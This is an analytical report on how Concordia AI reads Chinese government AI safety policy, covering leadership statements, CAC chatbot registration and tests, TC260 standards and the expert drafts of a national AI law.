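# Concordia AI's analysis of Chinese government AI safety policy and standards

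## Who Concordia AI is and how it reads Chinese policy documents

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Readers abroad know it mainly for its English-language accounts of what the Chinese government is doing about AI risk. This is hard to follow from outside because China has no single AI law. Its policy is spread across speeches by Communist Party leaders, ministry rules, technical standards and city development plans, most of them in Chinese and many of them not binding. Concordia collects these documents, summarises the passages on safety and judges how much each one matters. It focuses mainly on frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable AI systems. These include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, where a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

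### People and publications

Brian Tse founded Concordia and is its chief executive. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor page from a Singapore conference on AI. Kwan Yee Ng leads the work on international governance. She previously worked with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi at Peking University, and Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng* also lists her as a writer for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a multi-government review of the evidence. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad are credited on much of the recent policy analysis.

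Concordia's flagship publication is the report *State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia, then called Concordia Consulting, published the first edition of about 160 pages in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Tse gave it to other attendees. The second edition (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a deck of 107 slides published in May 2024, covered research, industry and public opinion as well as government policy. A third edition followed in 2025. Wagner, Lindblad, Ng and Tse wrote the fourth, which was published in July 2026 and covers July 2025 to June 2026.

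Between reports, Concordia AI publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which had about 700 subscribers in May 2024 and released its 31st regular brief on 29 October 2026. Concordia also maintains a database of Chinese AI governance documents, both domestic and international, where readers can find the original source for a claim.

### Who can bind whom

The Party sets the direction and the state turns it into rules. The Party's Central Committee holds a full session, called a plenum, once or twice a year. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng ranked the documents from these meetings among the most authoritative signs of the leadership's thinking. One of them, the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, calls for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. A plenum decision commits officials, but regulators cannot fine companies for breaching it.

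China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passes laws, as does its Standing Committee, which meets throughout the year. The State Council, China's cabinet, drafts many of these laws and can issue its own regulations. The ministries and agencies below it write the detailed rules. The most important agency for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which led work on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

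TC260, the committee that writes most of the technical standards on AI safety, formally belongs to the national standards administration. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place it under the CAC, along with the national computer emergency response centre. Their placement is more useful for understanding who steers the committee. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, argues that after its generative AI rules, the CAC held back from new binding law and kept its influence through TC260's documents instead.

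Other ministries are involved in AI too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing AI models often have no authority to regulate them. So a technically impressive Chinese document on frontier risks may come from a body that cannot make anyone act on it.

### Sorting documents by force

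Concordia sorts Chinese policy documents before interpreting them. Zhou, Ng and Tse divided domestic policy into five layers, which Ng described as ranging from harder measures, such as binding regulations, to softer ones, such as voluntary standards.

| Layer | Who issues it | Who has to follow it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National guidance | Party leadership, State Council | Officials, who turn it into rules and budgets | The 2024 Government Work Report, with its "AI+" programme |
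| National regulations | CAC and other ministries | Companies offering the services in question | Rules on generative AI services |
| Science and technology ethics | Science ministry and others | Institutions and firms doing certain kinds of research | Ethics reviews for AI, created in 2023 |
| Voluntary standards | TC260, other standards bodies | Nobody directly | TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI security |
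| Local policy | Provincial and city governments | Mostly local agencies | Large-model plans in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong |

The layers form only a loose hierarchy. National guidance is at the top, even though it contains no rules a company could break, because everything below is supposed to follow from it. Concordia reads local plans, the lowest layer, partly as forecasts of national policy, since the central government has long tested policies in the provinces before adopting them nationally.

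The distinction between voluntary and binding documents is also unclear in practice. The generative AI rules require companies to assess their own services before registering them with the government, and Ng says those self-assessments largely follow the February 2024 TC260 document. A company that ignored this voluntary document would presumably have trouble getting registered. Concordia has described the document's status in different ways. Zhou, Ng and Tse called it China's first national standard on generative AI security. A few months later, Ng called it a technical document that the committee was still turning into a national standard, which would have greater authority. Her later description is more careful, and the difference matters when judging how firmly the state has committed itself.

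### Background, then implications

A typical newsletter entry separates the facts from Concordia's judgement. It starts with a "Background" paragraph that gives the issuing body and the date, usually with a link to the Chinese text. It then summarises the safety content and ends with Concordia's judgement under "Implications".

Issue 24 of AI Safety in China, from late 2025, for example, covered a white paper on arms control that the State Council Information Office had released on 27 November. The white paper calls risks involving both AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Under "Implications", Concordia wrote that this appeared to be the first document directly from the central government to highlight that risk. It then qualified this finding, noting that the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters did not mention AI-driven risks, and that the chemical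 passage might only reflect a wish to advertise a workshop that China had recently co-hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

Three questions keep coming back in these verdicts.

A document's rank does not determine whether it binds anyone. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, AI Safety in China described the change as a policy signal that created no new binding obligations, although it was in a statute. Concordia treats scholars' proposals with the same caution. Issue 24 reported that Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar, wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend dangerous AI development. It added that a comprehensive AI law was not then an urgent priority for the legislature, and that Zhou conceded that China's lawyers disagreed about whether one was needed.

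Concordia looks at how much room a text gives to frontier risks and how much to content security, because content security takes up most of what Chinese regulators actually test for. Content security means preventing AI output that Chinese rules forbid, including political, discriminatory and unlawful material. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page AI safety report that discussed one frontier risk, loss of control. The report ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, reasoning that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon. Concordia reported the ranking and said it was surprised that the report didn't cover chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, because the academy's president had stressed those dangers in public.

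Concordia sometimes draws inferences from thinner evidence. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 issue of AI Safety in China, discusses a report on AI agents that dealt mostly with data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia inferred "some concern" about loss of human control from two phrases about constraining autonomy and intervening in systems. The inference is reasonable, but the phrases could also describe ordinary engineering practice.

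Concordia checks whether a document's wording is new. Official Chinese texts repeat set phrases for years, so a change can reflect a decision, but it can also reflect who drafted the text. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) organises, produced a report that covered frontier risks in far more depth than the conference's earlier publications. Concordia thought the report might influence the CAC. But the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, so Concordia concluded that experts were driving the subject and the top leadership was not yet backing it.

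A method based on documents will tend to miss pressure that nobody writes down. *Nathan Goes to China*, a summer 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes Chinese AI companies as in contact with regulators every week and sometimes every day. The CAC presumably tells companies some of what it wants in those conversations without ever publishing it.

### One word for safety and security

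The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse explained that specialists writing in English use "AI safety" to mean protecting people from harm that AI systems might cause through accidents or misuse, and "AI security" to mean protecting the systems themselves from attack. Because the Chinese term covers both, they write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Jeffrey Ding also uses "safety/security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of his translation newsletter.

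The translation of *anquan* can change what a committee appears to do. China's AI Industry Alliance, a government-backed association, has an *anquan zhili weiyuanhui* (安全治理委员会). "Safety governance committee" suggests a group worried about dangerous AI, while "security governance committee" could equally describe one that polices data and forbidden content. The benchmark the committee published did focus more on data and forbidden content. In a single report, Concordia calls it the "Safety and Security Governance Committee" in the chapter on industry and the "AI Safety Governance Committee" on the page about Concordia's own achievements, which include a seat as the committee's deputy chief expert.

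The state makes such translation choices too. TC260's own English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses "safety" in the title. That translation is legitimate, and it is also the one most likely to sound familiar to a foreign reader thinking about frontier risks.

### Analyst and participant

Concordia says openly that it takes part in the field it describes. It holds its own safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI gathering. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* announces the 2025 forum, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the speakers in 2026. According to *Brian Tse*, his profile at the AI governance research centre GovAI, Tse advises the conference on governance, sits on the AI Industry Alliance's safety committee and serves as an AI expert for a national think tank. In 2025 he argued in *Time* magazine that China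 takes AI safety seriously and that the United States should do the same.

Concordia also helps write documents that it later reports on. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab partnered with Concordia to publish a framework for managing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, according to issue 26 of AI Safety in China. Concordia's partner on the framework therefore has a leading role in writing the standards that Concordia assesses.

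Concordia's involvement in TC260's Framework itself is unconfirmed for all three editions. Sheehan and Singer describe the acknowledgments in version 2.0 as a list of research laboratories, universities, companies and influential technical organisations close to the government. They name Alibaba and Huawei but not Concordia. The CAC's announcement of that version, which Geopolitechs translated, refers only in general terms to AI institutions, research institutes and businesses.

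Concordia stated in 2024 that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it. It disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore as a potential conflict of interest, and said that none were related to the report. It did not name the companies or say how much they paid.

All this plausibly biases Concordia's readings. It depends on invitations and advisory seats in Beijing, so it has reasons not to offend, and its mission includes international cooperation, so it has reasons to find common ground. For example, the 2024 report described the AI Industry Alliance's safety committee as the part of the alliance most active on frontier safety. That judgement may well be right, but the report did not disclose until 28 slides later that Concordia was the committee's deputy chief expert.

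Yet Concordia does publish unwelcome findings. In the same report, it wrote that China's top leaders were promoting AI without any apparent focus on frontier safety, and that Ant Group's claim to have nearly a fifth of its large-model technical staff working on ethics was hard to verify. Its testing platform rates Chinese models as less safe than the leading American ones. The Cognitive Revolution notes that Concordia publishes these results openly online in Chinese and English, without apparent difficulty.

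Concordia's access is also valuable. Ding and the Carnegie researchers work from Chinese sources too, but few outsiders attend the industry committees, know the people who draft the standards and follow the output week after week. Foreign institutions evidently value this. Concordia has briefed the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind on its findings, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

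Concordia's omissions are more likely to distort the picture. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI. Concordia's 2024 report treats content security as competing for regulators' attention and does not discuss censorship as a harm in its own right. This follows from the report's focus on frontier risks, and it is also the safest position for an organisation in Beijing. Concordia is among the best-placed readers to judge how far a Chinese text deals with biological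 weapons or loss of control, but other sources are needed to understand how the same text affects political speech.

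## What Party leaders have said about AI safety

National guidance, the top layer of Chinese policy in Concordia's classification, sets priorities for officials but places no direct duty on companies. Few analysts dispute that since 2024 the leadership has raised AI safety in these texts more often and in more detail. But they disagree about which dangers the leaders mean, because the leaders have seldom specified them.

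### The Third Plenum decision

The Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years to set domestic goals, took place on 15–18 July 2024. Its decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The clause does not specify the risks, the kind of oversight or the agency responsible.

Concordia AI therefore interpreted the clause largely from its context. In its review of 2024, published in January 2025, it concluded from the meeting's rank that AI safety was now a national priority. It noted that the Central Committee had placed the clause among matters of national security and public safety, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. It also noted that the official English version used "safety", where translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security". It then cited the study guide in which the Party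 explained the decision to its members, told them not to sacrifice safety for development, and urged "forward-looking prevention". Ng pointed out that Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, had co-edited the guide.

The clause's placement is more informative than its translation. AI is listed with biological security and natural disasters, fields in which a state prepares for rare but very large harms. But cybersecurity is on the same list, and much of the AI work done by China's cybersecurity officials is policing content. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the choice of "safety" in the translation mainly shows how the Party wanted foreigners to read the clause.

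Concordia forecast that the provision "will certainly be implemented", though the steps were still unclear. It did not know whether the provision would speed up a national AI law or change which institutions were in charge. It could already point to a draft list of standards from TC260, which included loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks. The forecast was safe because almost any new standard would count as implementation. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, were more guarded, calling the provision "potentially significant" and saying that major questions remained about what exactly worried China.

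On 12 August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, director of the CAC, told the state news agency Xinhua what he thought the decision meant for his field. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarised the interview. Zhuang wanted stronger domestic models and computing capacity, and guidance for applications in different industries. On safety, he promised standards for testing and emergency response, and named the misuse he wanted to prevent: leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property. In Concordia's summary, he did not mention weapons or loss of control.

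Concordia reported this without comment, in an issue it had shortened to fit a backlog of news. The interview deserved more attention, because Zhuang ran the CAC, the agency most likely to put the clause into practice. Four weeks later, TC260 published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which has a much longer list of dangers. The China Media Project (2024) noted that it even covers the risk of AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans. The CAC guides TC260, so the two views came from a regulator and a committee it guides. The Framework was not binding, whereas Zhuang was describing work the agency planned to do.

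### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo's two dozen members hold regular study sessions where an outside expert lectures and Xi speaks. Xinhua then publishes a summary, known as a readout. The Politburo held a session dedicated to AI in 2018 and did not hold another until 25 April 2025.

In 2025, Xi spoke mostly about AI development. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a readout translated into English by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, records his calls for superiority in AI, better domestic chips and software, and the use of AI in science. But he also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he asked for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response".

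Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* identified both phrases as new. The Chinese government had not previously called AI's risks unprecedented. Concordia considered the request for monitoring, warning and response one of the most specific passages on AI safety mechanisms in any high-level document. The Third Plenum had asked only for "oversight systems". Concordia thought the change might mean new standards or regulations would come sooner.

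Concordia cautioned that the readout was generic and mentioned neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most tasks. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition who had rarely spoken publicly about large models. Concordia took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was interested in AI broadly.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia discussed the precedents in more detail in DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University project's collection of expert comments on the session. They thought it unusual for a readout to have a full paragraph on safety, since readouts often include only a sentence or two. But leaders had already asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018, and ethics guidelines from 2021 and a revised national emergency plan from February 2025 referred to mechanisms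 like the ones Xi now wanted. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed frontier risks. They concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

Others in the forum took firmer positions. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed despite so much change in the technology. Scott Singer of Carnegie called the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected "imminent regulatory action". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society focused on Xi's call for home-grown chips and software, and saw it as a response to American technology controls. Concordia was more restrained than Singer, and later events support that restraint. About nine months later, Singer told the New York Times, in an article reprinted as The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), that China's rules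 focused more on information control and data protection, while California's new law made companies plan for an AI system escaping human control.

Analysts also disagreed about who had influenced Xi. ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, compared the readout with material from the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions had launched that February as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. One of the association's documents proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. ChinaTalk concluded that the ideas of safety-minded experts, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, had reached the top of the Party. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) were more tentative, writing that people around the association "may be influencing" the leadership.

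The resemblance is real, but Chinese emergency plans also commonly use the terms "warning" and "response", as the precedents Wagner and Zhou found show. ChinaTalk itself mentions that Xue's last lecture to the Politburo, in 2019, was on emergency management. Xi's advisers could have taken the phrase from plans for floods and epidemics without having superintelligence in mind.

### From "controllable" to "loss of control"

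The word "controllable" causes a similar difficulty. In April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that new technologies must be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI took this to suggest that he was concerned about losing control of AI. The phrase is weak evidence of that, because it was a slogan that was already at least seven years old. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies lists other things "controllable" can refer to in Chinese AI policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

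*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is harder to read as a call for Chinese-made chips. The term first appeared in reports of the leadership's remarks on AI in January 2026. On 2 February, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* reported that state media had referred to AI "loss of control" after "a top leadership study session". Its headline did not name the session, and two sessions fit the description.

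On 20 January Xi addressed ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School. He called AI an "epoch-making" technological transformation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). The Star links that phrase to a warning, reported by state media, that China must not let the technology "spiral out of control". Trivium China, a policy consultancy, says Xinhua disclosed on 24 January how prominently AI's security risks had featured in the session. Concordia was probably referring to this session.

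Xi also discussed the risks of new technologies at the Politburo session on future industries on 30 January. In his speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026), which *Qiushi* later printed, he repeated the 2025 request for monitoring, warning and emergency response. This time he linked it to the risks of technology getting out of control, ethical lapses and data abuse. However, he was talking about new technologies in general, and AI was only one of them.

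The government left the warning out of its main planning document, the 15th Five-Year Plan. The plan was published in March 2026, and it sets priorities for 2026–2030 and influences budgets and regulators' agendas. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counted 30 mentions of AI. The planners promised risk management across the whole life of an AI system, with "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", which closely follows Xi's wording from April 2025. They also promised to strengthen existing algorithm registration and security assessments. The only specific examples of risks they gave were "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches".

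Concordia's headline claim was that AI safety had entered a Five-Year Plan for the first time, though it later acknowledged that the previous plan had briefly mentioned AI safety technology. Its more careful finding was that the new plan covered safety in several sections and in surprising detail. The plan did not name specific risks, which Concordia considered sensible for a document that has to last five years. That is a fair defence, but the planners were specific elsewhere, naming multimodal models, agents and swarm intelligence as technical priorities and repeatedly discussing AI's effect on jobs. They also called for "exploring pathways" towards AGI but, by Concordia's account, did not link it to any particular danger.

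The leaders' tone hardened that summer. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage. On 8 July, Xi described AI to Chinese scientists as an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from thinking that AI might go wrong to thinking that it was.

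Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. He told the audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the English version quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, and its memo collects statements that suggest China would cooperate. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) gives a more balanced account, in which safety is one of four themes alongside open-source cooperation, cultural diversity and global governance. Under safety, Xi asked countries both to keep AI "always under human control" and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Chinese officials usually direct at American technology restrictions.

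Arcesati called the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The Star's account of 20 January suggests an earlier one, though Xi may not have meant AI alone on that occasion. Arcesati also noted that Xi separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models. But an essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had defined human control broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. She was not convinced that China's leaders shared the worry, common among foreign safety researchers, that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended.

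The CAC's language then moved closer to Xi's. In 2024 the agency's director had talked about personal data, fake information and intellectual property. On 10 September 2026 Concordia AI published Brief #28 under the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks" (AIxBio refers to risks from combining AI and biology). The change matters more coming from the CAC than from a think tank because the CAC decides which public AI services can launch, though flagging a risk does not oblige companies to test for it.

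### Concern, control or diplomacy

Analysts offer three main explanations for this language. The leaders may fear frontier risks. They may want tighter political control over a technology that produces speech. Or they may be presenting China as a responsible power, especially to countries that distrust the United States. A single speech can serve all three purposes. Comparing the audience for each statement with the risks the leader mentions helps to tell the motives apart.

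| Statement | Main audience | Specific risks named |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum clause, July 2024 | Officials | None |
| CAC director's interview, August 2024 | Chinese public and industry | Data leaks, fake information, intellectual property violations |
| Politburo readout, April 2025 | Officials | None |
| Xi's Politburo speech, January 2026 | Officials | Technology out of control, ethical lapses, data abuse |
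| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Officials | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches |
| Xi's World AI Conference speech, July 2026 | Foreign and Chinese | Loss of control, malicious use |

Diplomacy explains part of the pattern. Chinese leaders gave some of their most vivid warnings to foreign audiences. At Davos in January 2024, Li called human control a red line, and a year later Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety measures there to the brakes on a car. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) described the Shanghai speech as AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's forum that China had more reason to address shared international fears now that its models were nearing the frontier. She left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

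Still, Xi warned ministers, provincial leaders and the Politburo in January, six months before he used similar words in Shanghai. He would have had little need to do that if he were only performing for foreigners. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Party publishes these speeches knowing that foreigners will read them, but it suggests that diplomacy is more likely an additional motive than the whole explanation.

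Those who see China's AI safety policy as political control point to what regulators do. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter from the China Media Project, quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's claim that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us" and responds that a substantial part of the CAC's tests checks for conformity with the Party's own idea of safety. The Star reports that when the start-up Zhipu AI filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the burden of rules requiring it to block information the government deemed illegal. Sheehan and Singer write that concern about loss of control over AI and the abuse of open-source models was growing by late 2025, while attention to content remained steady.

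This evidence shows which risks the state has acted on so far. It is a weaker guide to what Xi fears, since a government can take a danger seriously before it knows how to test for it. The November 2025 report from the industry ministry's think tank rated loss of control as severe but unlikely to happen soon, which suggests how officials could take the risk seriously without yet acting on it. Concordia's record of when new phrases appeared is therefore more reliable than any conclusion about motive. By 2026 Xi had mentioned loss of control to his own officials as a danger, but planners had not included it among the dangers they listed for the next five years.

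Actions that require sacrifice would help more than another speech in deciding between the explanations. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's words lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, also in the DigiChina forum, expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. Limits alone would prove little, since, as Arcesati warned, restrictions on Chinese open models might reflect worry about leaking technology as much as worry about safety. The same doubt applies to the AI export controls that Concordia AI covered in October 2026.

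A more telling sign would be the CAC refusing to register a model for giving useful help with a pathogen or evading human control in testing, even though it had passed every content check. Neither censorship nor diplomacy would easily explain such a refusal, particularly if the CAC kept it quiet.

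## Binding rules: the generative AI measures and the debate over a national AI law

The CAC can already keep a model off the market, because a company needs its approval before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. That power comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The Interim Measures are ministry-level rules, which rank below a statute. China has no national AI law, though the government has discussed one since 2023.

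### Whom the rules cover

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and let its own staff use it without registering anything.

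Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, protect users' personal information, label synthetic images and video, and keep prohibited content out of the model's output. A provider that discovers unlawful output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

The stricter first draft, from April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, which no chatbot developer could have guaranteed. The final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia attributed the change to industry feedback and took it as a signal that the government wanted AI development to continue. It added that compliance still costs companies more than it would in most other countries.

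### Registering a chatbot

Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) describes how a company in China gets approval to launch a chatbot, relying on an explanation by a Chinese consulting company and on other analysts. The company first runs a safety assessment, putting questions from a prepared bank to the model and checking the answers. It also gives the cyberspace regulators access to the model before launch so that they can verify its performance themselves. The provincial and national cyberspace authorities must both approve the application before the chatbot goes on the public list. Baidu's ERNIE Bot was among the first to be listed, on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect.

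Concordia counted 238 systems registered in 2024 and 302 since the rules began. The CAC's tally reached 346 by the end of March 2025.

The procedure's Chinese name, *bei'an* (备案), means putting something on file, which normally requires only telling the authorities about an activity. Concordia wrote that the process "resembles a licensing regime", and the comparison fits because officials test the model before the public can use it, and a company can't lawfully launch without both approvals.

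### What the tests look for

The questions in the bank follow the technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. The document sorts risks into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in services where accuracy matters, such as medical information.

TC260 set numerical thresholds for many of the checks. Developers must inspect at least 4,000 samples of their training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit presumably stops developers from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

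The same document tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks. Ng listed these as deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. TC260 set no tests for any of these risks, so a provider could still register a model that does badly on all of them.

TC260 then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which came out in April 2025 and took effect that November. The main change was in its authority, since regulators and companies now work from a national standard instead of one committee's technical document. It is still formally voluntary, because the "T" marks a recommended standard. At least initially, the change did not improve coverage of frontier risks. Ng noted that the first draft of the standard, from May 2024, did not specify the long-term risks at all.

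### Could registration catch a dangerous model?

Ng thinks regulators could use the system to address frontier risks. If they became worried about AI helping to build biological weapons, she argued, they could ask developers to cover that risk in the self-assessments they already submit. The CAC could make this change without a new law. *The State of AI Safety in China* made the same point, describing the current rules as a chance for regulators to experiment with tools that would also work on frontier AI. Chinese regulators can already examine a model before release and withhold approval, while many governments worried about frontier risks have neither power.

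But different questions would not be enough to show whether a model can help a trained biologist or break into a network over several hours. A question bank tests what a model says in response to questions, while testing for these capabilities takes specialists and much more time. The industry ministry's think tank acknowledged in its November 2025 report, covered by AI Safety in China, that Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks.

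The exemptions are harder to fix because the CAC could not do it by rewriting a standard. Some of the worst loss-of-control scenarios involve models that a company is still using internally, which the Interim Measures don't cover. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, create another gap. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that China's rules help innovation by focusing on service providers and exempting research and open-sourcing. According to AI Safety in China, the same experts conceded that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks" and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

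So Ng is right about the tools, but only for models that companies offer to the Chinese public as a service. Covering other models would require new rules, which is one reason the debate over a national AI law matters for frontier safety.

### Official signals, 2023 to 2025

The State Council "quietly announced" in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Concordia has tracked the official wording since then, and for two years it became weaker.

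After the June 2023 announcement, two planning documents from the National People's Congress (NPC) Standing Committee did not mention the AI law directly. In May 2024 the State Council listed it as "under preparation" for submission to the legislature, whose own plan referred more loosely to "legislative projects" on AI. That July a senior NPC official said in a speech that he would rather apply existing rules flexibly and try out local policies than pass national legislation immediately. Concordia concluded that lawmaking would be incremental. In January 2025 the Central Political and Legal Affairs Work Conference, the Party's annual meeting on law enforcement and legislative priorities, called for laws to fill gaps in areas including AI. Concordia reported this but still considered it uncertain whether or when a first draft would appear.

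The 2025 plans were vaguer again. The State Council no longer named an AI law and wrote only of legislation for AI's "healthy development". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported a more favourable interpretation by Zhang Linghan, a law professor who had led one of the expert drafts. She argued in *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that the approach was evolving, not stalled. She wrote that legislative plans were not rigid blueprints and that AI required changes across the legal system, for example in the Road Traffic Safety Law. Her argument is reasonable, but it would also give officials a convenient explanation for a delay.

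### The expert drafts

Scholars did not wait for the government. At least four groups have published drafts, none with any official status.

| Draft | Published | Form | Notable provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | August 2023, with versions 2.0 and 3.0 later | Comprehensive statute | Licensing for high-risk uses, whistleblower protection, ethics review |
| China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) | March 2024 | Comprehensive statute | Extra oversight of large foundation models, value alignment for AGI |
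| Nanjing University | April 2026 | Short "basic law" | Prohibited uses, a list of high-risk activities |
| Zhejiang University | Autumn 2026, version 2.0 in November | 99 articles in version 1.0 | User rights, simpler compliance, rules for AI agents |

Zhou Hui of CASS, a state research academy, led the drafting of the Model Law, which would go furthest in controlling risky systems. It would list dangerous uses of AI, require a government licence for them, and let most other uses go ahead with a filing. Version 3.0 combines licensing with ethics review and whistleblower protection. The whistleblower provision is small, but it could matter for frontier risks because employees are often the only people who know what an unreleased model did in testing.

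Zhang's group at CUPL focused less on licences and more on the model itself. Its draft singles out foundation models above an unspecified size and would require developers of AGI to align their systems with human values. Both groups would relax liability for open-source AI, so neither draft fully closes the gap that the *Science* article identified. Officials from the legislature's legal commission, the CAC and the foreign and science ministries attended a meeting on the CUPL draft, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

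The Nanjing scholars' draft is only 13 pages long, while the CASS and CUPL drafts are about 30 pages each. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector, and this draft is the basic law. It bans uses such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk category includes systems whose capacity for automated decisions or "social mobilization" could trigger systemic risk. AI Safety in China described the draft as much less comprehensive than the European Union's AI Act.

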